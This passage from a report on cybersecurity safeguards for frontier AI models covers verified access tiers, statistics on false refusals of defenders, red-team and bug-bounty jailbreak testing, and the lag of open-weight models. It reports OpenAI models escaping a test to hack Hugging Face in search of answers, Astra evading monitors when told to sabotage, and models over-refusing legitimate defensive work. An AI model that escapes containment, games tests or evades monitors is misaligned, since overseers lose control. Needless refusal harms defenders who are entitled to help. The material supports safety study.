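In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to extend the Cyber Verification Program to Mythos. It did so in October, with three tiers. The table compares them with Daybreak.

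| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity and intended use | Malware analysis, confirming flaws and testing patches, on some models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses only | The organisation, its security skills and its intended use | Authorised attack testing; fewer refusals on Astra; specialised models |
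| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration; secure logins | Malware analysis, incident response and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also proof of security work and staff background checks | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also an in-depth review with the US government | Authorised attack testing of critical systems such as power grids |

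Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand is currently slowing Red Team Access reviews. It moved existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access without making them reapply.

Anthropic prohibits some work in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system with traffic until it stops working) and mass destruction of data. By default, its approval covers only an organisation's own security work, so a firm that wants to test its clients' systems needs separate permission. OpenAI requires members to have permission for any system they test and doesn't let them pass Daybreak access on to customers.

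The two companies now differ most in what they offer individuals. An independent researcher with Defense Access can use Anthropic's strongest security model, Mythos 5.2, for defensive work. The same researcher can join Daybreak Blue but will normally get Astra only with its standard safeguards.

### What identity adds to a prompt

Verification can help a developer distinguish honest testers from attackers when their prompts look the same. Suppose 80 honest testers and 20 attackers ask for a working exploit. Without more information, the developer must either help all 20 attackers or block all 80 testers. If an identity check approves 72 of the testers and one attacker, the developer can help the approved group, in which only 1 person in 73 is an attacker.

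The check also makes honest testers without approval look more suspicious. Attackers were 20% of the original group, but they are 19 of the 27 people without approval, or about 70%. This gives the developer a stronger reason to block everyone without approval, including the eight honest testers. Better verification therefore leaves an honest person who isn't approved worse off.

Verification may also discourage misuse, because a person who has given their real name has more to lose and can't as easily return with a new account. But OpenAI concedes in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". It combines them with its other safeguards, which keep running after approval.

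### Privacy

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let an outside company keep their data. Forrester noted in June that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had negotiated, and that they could not opt out. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular but considered it essential, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

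Both companies have since tried to separate monitoring from access to the data. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing. Customers keep the content in their own storage, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across this content, and if they find one, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content to appeal.

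Anthropic then announced a similar system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers will be able to keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic will send alerts to their staff instead of having its own employees review them. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* treats this as a reversal after pressure from businesses, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that 30-day retention is still the default. Until the new system is ready, only eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention, and only for their own internal applications.

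Sending alerts to the customer works well if someone has stolen an employee's login, because the customer wants to stop the thief, but badly if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI still receives a category and a severity rating, though these may not be enough to distinguish an attack from a penetration test.

Verified defenders usually give up more privacy than other customers. Anthropic requires data retention in its verification programme unless an organisation has an exemption, and individuals must provide photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, though customers can apply for that separately.

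### Small and foreign defenders

A freelance penetration tester may need exploits as much as a large firm does, but individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red or Red Team Access. Setting up a company only partly solves this, because a legitimate new firm could easily fail Anthropic's requirements. Anthropic accepts a testing firm that has a professional accreditation or recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. Without either, the firm must have existed for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent client work.

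A defender's country can also affect their access. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI restricts access in what it calls high-risk jurisdictions. These concerns are reasonable after a state-sponsored espionage campaign, but a hospital's security team could lose access because of its country's government, even if nobody doubts the team.

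The developers mainly reply that they are widening access as their safeguards improve. In six months, Anthropic has gone from working with about 50 selected partners to accepting individual applicants. It has also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that it would sometimes turn down eligible applicants by mistake. Rejected applicants can now try again after seven days. Cost is a separate barrier, and Forrester argues that Mythos widens the gap between rich and poor organisations.

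### Stolen and misused accounts

Looser safeguards make a verified account more valuable to steal. Anthropic reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved credentials taken from business customers. Both companies therefore require stronger account security from verified users. For their most permissive access, they require phishing-resistant logins, which an attacker can't capture with a fake login page.

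Anthropic also requires API keys (the codes that let software use an account) for Defense Access to expire within seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From December 15, 2026, it won't allow these keys at all. OpenAI accepts API requests for its GPT-6 Cyber model only from network addresses on an approved list.

Verified access does not stop an approved employee from misusing their own login. Background checks and limits on the number of users reduce that risk, and monitoring may catch some of the remaining misuse.

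### Who decides who is a defender

Helton (2026), a security practitioner, wrote in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that Anthropic had hand-picked the organisations that could use Mythos. Forrester complains more broadly that Anthropic sets the limits for security teams around the world "without any real public governance structure".

OpenAI answered this kind of objection in April. It didn't think it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised to use clear, objective criteria that it could increasingly automate. Identity checks fit that description. But OpenAI now also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which requires a lot of judgement and probably favours well-known organisations.

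Anthropic publishes a detailed list of the evidence it accepts, which makes its decisions easier to predict. It still reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and rejected applicants have to reapply to the same company. The US government is the only public authority that takes part in reviewing Specialized Access, so a foreign power company that wants its own grid tested at this level has to satisfy a review involving another country's government.

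## What false refusals cost defenders

A defender who gets a false refusal can reword the request, do the work by hand or switch to another model. Each of these takes time, which matters little in a routine code review but a lot while an intruder is still inside the network. Researchers have measured how often some older models refused defenders, but not how much damage the refusals caused.

### Refusals at a student competition

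The most detailed evidence comes from Scale AI's *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In the competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Each exchange was one request and one answer. The answers came from three models released in 2024, which refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Refusals included flat denials, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and answers too generic to use.

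| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Contains attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Contains no attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| Contains a sign of authorisation, such as "blue team" (the defending side) | 21.8% |
| Contains no sign of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening (changing settings to make a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
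| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Students who said they were authorised got more refusals. Campbell and colleagues suggest that saying so may mark the request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned that attackers often say the same thing. When a request contained both attack vocabulary and a sign of authorisation, the models refused half the time.

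Single words don't seem to have triggered the refusals. The researchers trained one program to predict refusals from a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning, and another to predict them from attack words and signs of authorisation alone. Given one refused and one answered prompt, the first program would pick out the refused one about 83% of the time and the second about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. So teaching models to ignore a list of alarming words would probably not solve the problem.

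### How reliable the figures are

Some of these comparisons involve very few prompts. The published percentages imply that about 118 of the 2,390 prompts contained attack vocabulary and that only about ten of those also contained a sign of authorisation, so the 50% refusal rate would represent about five refusals. The paper's text gives no counts for individual tasks, but the 43.8% refusal rate for system hardening could come from as few as 7 refusals out of 16 prompts.

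The researchers labelled the prompts by keyword search, sometimes incorrectly. "Our network" and "competition" counted as signs of authorisation, though a prompt can contain either without claiming permission. A request to harden a server against an exploit would usually have counted as vulnerability assessment, because the software assigned the first category that matched.

The software also searched the answers for typical refusal phrases, including "potentially malicious". A helpful explanation of a malware sample could contain that phrase, so the measured refusal rate for malware analysis may be too high. Three authors checked 200 answers by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, while the software had flagged 50%.

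Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't follow. The software agreed with the authors on 80% of the sample, so it must have wrongly flagged 35 answers and missed 5 refusals. It was therefore right about 65 of the 100 answers it flagged, and 5 of the 100 it didn't flag were really refusals. If the same error rates applied to the full set, where the software flagged only 12.2%, the true refusal rate would be:

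0.122 × 0.65 + 0.878 × 0.05 ≈ 0.123

That is almost exactly the reported rate. The overall figure may therefore be about right even if some of the comparisons are not.

It is also unclear how many refusals were mistakes. One student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Anthropic's July 2026 rules would class this as high-risk dual use and block it for general users. Requests with attack vocabulary may have been riskier on average, and the paper doesn't describe matching them with otherwise identical requests without that vocabulary.

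When the researchers rewrote prompts to remove signs of authorisation, the refusal rate for that group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But they seem to have rewritten only prompts that a model had already refused, and the model would probably have answered some of those on a second try even without changes.

The study is also weak evidence about today's products, because safety training and classifiers have changed a lot since 2024. It doesn't show whether refusals hurt the students' defence either. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but report no result.

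### The Hugging Face intrusion

A more recent case shows how a refusal can affect defenders during a real attack. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on the servers of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. The intruder stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI (2026) later found that the intruder was a group of its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and were looking for the test's answers. The test was run with reduced refusals and no production classifiers.

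After a security incident, Hugging Face wanted AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work. Staff had to submit real attack commands and exploit code, so their requests contained much of the same text as an attacker's. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable and reports that they "largely refused".

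These refusals were probably mistakes even under Anthropic's own rules. In the list it published earlier that month, Anthropic classed log analysis and incident response as benign and said that any blocks on such work were likely to be false positives.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. Hugging Face now advises defenders to vet a capable model before an attack and have it ready to run themselves. It adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

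The disclosure doesn't say how much time defenders lost to the refusals. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an article for the security group Cisco Talos, says that switching models delayed the response. It also notes that Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, so it could switch far more easily than most organisations. A theatre with one IT worker would probably have had to read the log by hand.

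### Why a suspected flaw needs a demonstration

Blocks on exploit development can also affect defenders who only want to fix their software. The missing check in the ticketing program would be harmless if another part of the program rejected negative orders before any money moved, and a defender can find out whether it does in seconds by running a proof of concept.

Working demonstrations save more time when there are many suspected flaws. If a scan lists 100, of which 20 are real, and a model can produce a demonstration for each real one, the programmer can start patching straight away. Without demonstrations, she has to investigate all 100 herself.

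A demonstration also helps her decide what to fix first. An input that crashes a program proves there is a bug, but not that an attacker could take control of the computer. After writing the patch, she can run the demonstration again to check that it no longer works. According to a comment quoted by Willison (2026) during the June dispute over Fable 5, this is "the find, fix, and test loop defenders run every day", and developers can't remove this ability without making models worse at fixing bugs.

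For the ticketing bug, a developer could allow the test order and still block a script that collects credits from every theatre. This compromise works less well for a browser flaw, because showing that an attacker could take control requires much of the work of building the exploit.

### Complaints from security companies

Bianco calls the time that defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty". He thinks it was worth accepting when the leading commercial models were far better than the alternatives, but he thinks open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning. He recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse. These records would be valuable because they would cover current models and real work.

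TechTarget reports a similar problem at ExtraHop, a company that sells threat-detection software. Its engineers asked several AI agents to investigate whether anyone had exploited a known Windows flaw, and many of the models refused. One major model refused no matter how the engineers phrased the request. The Agentic SOC Alliance, which fifteen security vendors formed in July, has proposed a design that lets a security team switch models when one refuses a task.

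Switching models can also hurt defenders if the replacement is worse at the job. In tests by the security company Palo Alto Networks, no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities, and the major models' findings overlapped surprisingly little. If one model refuses, defenders could therefore miss flaws that the others wouldn't find.

These companies sell security products, and some would benefit if customers wanted systems that work with many models. Their examples are still believable, especially since Hugging Face had the same experience, but they don't show how common the problem is.

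### Whether refusals favour attackers

Bianco argues that refusals don't hinder attackers, because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Campbell and colleagues also think refusals put defenders at a disadvantage, and Willison considers the Hugging Face case the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models hurts defence.

Refusals hurt defenders more than attackers only if attackers have a substitute nearly as good as the blocked model and defenders find it harder to switch. If the substitute is much worse, attackers lose something valuable. If it is just as good and easy for everyone to adopt, defenders can switch to it and lose very little.

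Defenders probably find it harder than attackers to switch models. Their employers may have to approve the new model and buy computers to run it, perhaps in the middle of an attack, while attackers can prepare in advance.

The effect of safeguards on attackers and defenders depends heavily on how good the substitute model is. As an invented example, suppose a hosted model completes 60% of one kind of security task, and its safeguards stop attackers 90% of the time and defenders 12% of the time. Anyone who is stopped uses an open-weight model instead, and defenders' completion rate drops by a further 30 percentage points because they have to switch in a hurry.

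| Open-weight model's success rate | Attackers' average loss | Defenders' average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.90 × 20 = 18 points | 0.12 × (20 + 30) = 6 points |
| 58% | 0.90 × 2 = 1.8 points | 0.12 × (2 + 30) = 3.8 points |

Refusals hurt attackers more than defenders when the open-weight model is clearly worse, but hurt defenders more when it is nearly as good. Penetration testers do badly in both cases, losing 45 points in the first and about 29 in the second if the safeguards stop them as often as attackers. The argument that refusals favour attackers is therefore strongest for people whose legitimate work looks most like an attack. Even where defenders lose more on average, the safeguards could still be worthwhile, because preventing one serious attack may matter more than avoiding many delays.

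Nobody has published reliable values for most of these numbers. Campbell and colleagues measured refusals only among defenders, so their study doesn't show how much refusals hinder attackers. They expect defenders' disadvantage to grow as defenders rely more on agents, because a person can retry after a refusal, while an agent might leave a system exposed and report the job as finished. That is plausible, but they didn't test any agents. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) calls for working with experienced practitioners to design tests of how much different models help attackers and defenders. He also points out that a US ban on Chinese models would have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2.

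The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence about attackers than it first appeared. The intruder was using a model whose safeguards OpenAI had removed for a test. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it didn't know which model was involved, and a criminal with an unrestricted model seemed a reasonable guess. A later OpenAI technical report concludes that the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. Detection might have come too late to stop the intrusion, but these safeguards could have hindered the attacker as well as the defender.

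### How the developers have responded

Anthropic expected the wide safety margin on Fable 5 to frustrate users, and it told reporters in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, but its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

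Fable 5.2 brought a further cut of about 60%. If both reductions applied fully to the same user, 100 interruptions would fall to 16. But the two figures measure slightly different things, and neither separates false refusals from correct ones. They also don't measure how often Fable 5 interrupted defenders to begin with, so a penetration tester could still be blocked often even after a large reduction.

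Anthropic has a commercial reason to reduce false refusals. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these refusals.

Falling back to a weaker model limits the harm from a false refusal only if the weaker model accepts the task. Claude Opus also refused much of Hugging Face's log analysis, so falling back from Fable to Opus might not have helped.

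Verified access deals with the problem more directly, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the intrusion. But defenders need to apply before they are attacked, because even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is as long as the weekend in which the intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems.

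## How the safeguards hold up under testing, and what they cannot reach

Safeguards delay honest users and sometimes refuse their legitimate requests, so it matters how well the safeguards stop attackers. Developers test them before a release by having people and other models try to break them. A task-specific jailbreak gets the model to complete one forbidden task. A universal jailbreak works on most or all forbidden tasks, so an attacker who finds one can keep using it.

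### Attacks on Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic expected its classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts" (people who attack systems to find their weaknesses), but not to be unbreakable. For most of the tests, it wrote a set of offensive tasks, such as exploiting a flaw or building ransomware. It chose tasks that two older models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete, so if a tester failed, the safeguards were probably the reason.

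| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions within hours; later, some steps of longer attacks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
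| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack, about five more on a universal one | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

AISI made the most worrying progress. Within hours, its testers had a jailbreak that produced answers to questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get an agent through several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it through a whole attack. AISI was still improving its method when Fable 5 launched. It warned against comparing these times with those from its tests of other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks.

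A jailbreak that keeps failing partway is of little use for a long attack on a modern browser, but it could be enough to exploit the ticketing bug.

Another partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, got no harmful answers to single requests about attacks, even when it tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks. This is compatible with AISI's result if the safeguards are good at stopping known jailbreaks but skilled people can still invent new ones.

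The bug bounty, which Anthropic ran with the security company Gray Swan, paid people for successful jailbreaks. Both successes in the public contest were on simpler tasks that defenders also perform. The figures work out to about 36 seconds per attempt on average, so most attempts probably involved much less persistence than AISI's. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might be able to do.

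The private contest is weaker evidence than its perfect record suggests. If each attempt had an independent 0.15% chance of success, 2,000 attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.0015)^2000 ≈ 0.05

The true success rate could therefore plausibly be as high as 0.15%, 75 times the rate in the public contest. Anthropic paid testers by the hour to continue the private contest, partly because it was so hard that they might otherwise have lost interest.

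Two other firms had less success than Trajectory Labs. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware and failed. ALICE found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but it couldn't get the model to complete any of the assigned tasks.

Anthropic's automated attacker gives the clearest comparison between models. It was a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals, and it could rewind after a block and split a task into smaller pieces. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its normal safeguards, but got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. Anthropic thinks the 5% isn't a serious weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and dual use. However, Anthropic developed this attacker while improving the classifiers, so they may have become especially good at stopping this attacker.

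Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That seems right for someone working alone with public jailbreaks. A well-funded team could probably repeat what AISI did, but it would also have to avoid getting its accounts banned.

### Attacks on GPT-6 Astra's safeguards

OpenAI first replayed old jailbreaks and systematic variations of them against Astra and its safeguards. None produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, the set of known browser-engine flaws. Separate automated searches found the new jailbreaks that OpenAI added protections against before release.

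One measured part of this automated testing used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, on a single A100 AI chip, not counting the computing that the attacking models used. OpenAI's attackers could often read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which outsiders can't see. So an outsider would probably need more computing to find the same jailbreaks, though OpenAI doesn't estimate how much more.

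Four private firms also attacked Astra. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, which helped them look for weak points. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required getting help that OpenAI's policies forbid without making the model too much worse at the task. The limit on impairment is reasonable, because an impaired model may write exploits that don't work, but it also means the firms could have found minor jailbreaks that didn't count.

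OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the four firms spent, and its criteria differ from Anthropic's, so the results can't show which company's safeguards are harder to break. Both sets of tests suggest that persistent, well-equipped attackers can find new jailbreaks, and that the companies need to find and fix them quickly.

AISI's published tests of Astra examined a different protection, monitoring an agent's written reasoning. Astra obeyed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control might be able to hide its plans from a monitor. AISI didn't test whether Astra does this, but OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage.

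### The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, citing national security, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. According to Tom's Hardware, this included Anthropic employees who weren't US citizens. Anthropic couldn't reliably check each user's nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

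Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. Weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic also trained the stricter classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false refusals.

On June 26, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the negotiations had made significant progress. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the suspension.

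Anthropic concluded that this was a minor jailbreak, which had exposed only routine defensive work. The government's view is less clear. It evidently thought the finding justified restricting the models, and it lifted the restrictions after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account of this test of its own safeguards is accurate, the government's testers thought highly even of the version that Amazon had bypassed.

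Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and to warn it promptly about serious jailbreaks. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The episode shows why a successful jailbreak can be a poor measure of danger. Amazon had shown that someone could get past the safeguards, but Anthropic's comparison showed that this jailbreak gave an attacker little that other models didn't already offer. Anthropic and the government had no agreed standard for weighing the two findings, and Anthropic proposed one in early July.

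### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores a jailbreak on four axes. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same work | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
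| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain measures how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking ability. Ease of weaponisation measures how much skill with AI models the attacker needs. A jailbreak could help an expert hacker enormously but be very hard to use, or be easy to use but produce nothing of value.

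The four scores add up to a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic can then raise the level but not lower it. It might raise the level if the jailbreak revealed a severe flaw in widely used software, or if nobody could fix the jailbreak soon.

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of its other scores. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the jailbreak is serious in December 2021 but scores zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

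By this rule, the Amazon technique would probably be CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same work. AISI's jailbreak would be harder to score. It covered more than one kind of offensive question, which would count towards breadth, but it would score low on discoverability because AISI kept the method confidential. If someone published the method, its severity would rise even though the model's answers hadn't changed.

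This approach would help a government avoid shutting down a model over something anyone can already do. But the score depends heavily on choosing the right comparison. A weaker model that finds a flaw once in 50 tries isn't equal to one that finds it every time, and a tester who already knows where the flaw is can easily give the weaker model too much help. Anthropic also has an interest in low scores for its own models, so an outside body such as CAISI would be a more credible judge.

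The scale measures what gets through the safeguards, but even a successful block can reveal that a flaw exists, as CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* reported in October 2026.

### Why hosted safeguards don't bind open-weight models

When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computers, their requests don't go through the developer. The developer therefore can't screen or limit them, check the attacker's identity or close an account. The downloaded model includes its refusal training, but the attacker can often undo it with further training. The developer can't recall the model either, because others can keep sharing copies.

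Theft could put a closed model in the same position. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing its parameters. Those parameters also contain the model's hacking abilities.

Some open-weight models barely resist misuse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, didn't prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks. When AISI later tested Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model refused none of the tasks and needed no jailbreak, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

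### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers measure how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by finding an older closed model with similar results and comparing release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this in July 2026 with 70 short security tasks and a set of simulated company networks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research group Epoch AI. The newest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, from December 2026.

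| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI's index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models at the time | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months |

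Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. It judges that the gap has broadly held since July.

The last row probably makes the gap look slightly too small. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but didn't publish the parameters until November, so outsiders couldn't run it themselves until five months after Mythos 5 appeared. AISI had also found that Mythos 5 performed about as well as the earlier Mythos Preview, which a few organisations had been using since April. Counting from April, this level of ability took about seven months to become freely available.

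The December result rests on few runs. On one network with basic defences such as antivirus software, Kimi completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 did so in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. That difference could easily be chance. But the networks had security features that AISI's earlier ones lacked, so the result is still strong evidence of progress since July.

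Kimi models may still lag behind US models in exploit development. In July, Kimi K3 failed to gain full control of program execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. The strongest US models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. AISI's December result concerns attacks on networks, so it doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro has caught up at writing browser exploits.

### Distillation and the gap

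How the gap changes depends partly on how open-weight developers are catching up. They may be using distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Fable 5's classifiers are designed to block this.

Such blocks would slow open-weight developers considerably if they rely heavily on distillation, and the safeguards on closed models would then offer protection beyond those models. The delay would be much shorter if these developers mostly rely on their own research.

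The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. If American services block most requests for exploits, a competitor would have few good examples to copy, and refusals and classifiers would slow the spread of this ability as a side effect. This is plausible, but a developer could also train a model on exploits directly, since a computer can check whether an exploit works. Moonshot's progress on network attacks between July and October shows how quickly such a weakness might disappear.

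### What the extra time is worth

Open-weight models now perform about as well as Mythos 5 on some tests, so it is fair to say that safeguards only delay attackers' access to any particular level of ability. But closed models have improved too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models, with their safeguards disabled, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 managed it. Unlike AISI's first networks, this one has no planted route for an attacker.

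Each stronger closed model therefore starts a new delay before open-weight models catch up. As long as this gap lasts, attackers who depend on open-weight models will be several months behind defenders who can use the best closed ones.

The value of those months depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. Suppose a new model can find a set of flaws, and defenders fix a constant share of the remaining ones each month. The table uses invented rates to show how many would be left when an equally good open-weight model arrived.

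| Share fixed each month | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 70% |
| 15% | 52% | 32% |
| 30% | 24% | 8% |

Three more months help most at the middle rate, where they remove another 20% of the original flaws, because slow defenders fix few flaws in the extra time and fast ones have already fixed most of them. A patch also protects only the people who install it, so a theatre that never updates its ticketing program gains nothing from the delay.

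Jailbreaks can shorten the delay. Anthropic expected its safeguards to survive several days of expert attack, but they need to hold for months, which is possible only if Anthropic keeps finding and fixing weaknesses. Attackers who discover a jailbreak have a strong reason to keep it secret. An attacker with a secret jailbreak still has to keep using a service that may be monitoring the account, a risk that users of open-weight models don't face.

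Access matters as much as speed. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders who can use the most capable closed models. If a safeguard blocks a hospital's security team along with criminals, the team can't use those months to find flaws in the hospital's systems before an open-weight version is available to everyone.

Much of the time for protecting poorly defended targets has already passed. In July, Kimi K3 completed a full attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. Their simulation had no staff trying to stop the attack, so a real company might do better. But stronger safeguards on Astra or Fable do little to protect a small business that leaves known flaws unpatched, because an attacker may not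 need either model.

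## How a statistical watermark works in generated code

A watermark steers choices that a model would otherwise make at random, leaving a pattern that someone with the right key can find later.

### How a model picks each token

A language model writes one token at a time. Its vocabulary typically contains 50,000 tokens or more, and at every step the model gives each of them a score, called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

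p_k = e^(l_k) / Σ e^(l_i)

Here l_k is the logit of token k, p_k is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose a model is patching the ticketing program to reject any order for fewer than one ticket. It has written `if tickets` and can continue with either `< 1` or `<= 0`. If the model gives `<` and `<=` a probability of 50% each, a programmer who asks for the patch ten times will get each version about five times. Both versions fix the bug because tickets come in whole numbers, so a watermark can influence the choice without harming the program.

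### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme that many later ones extend. For each new token, it works like this:

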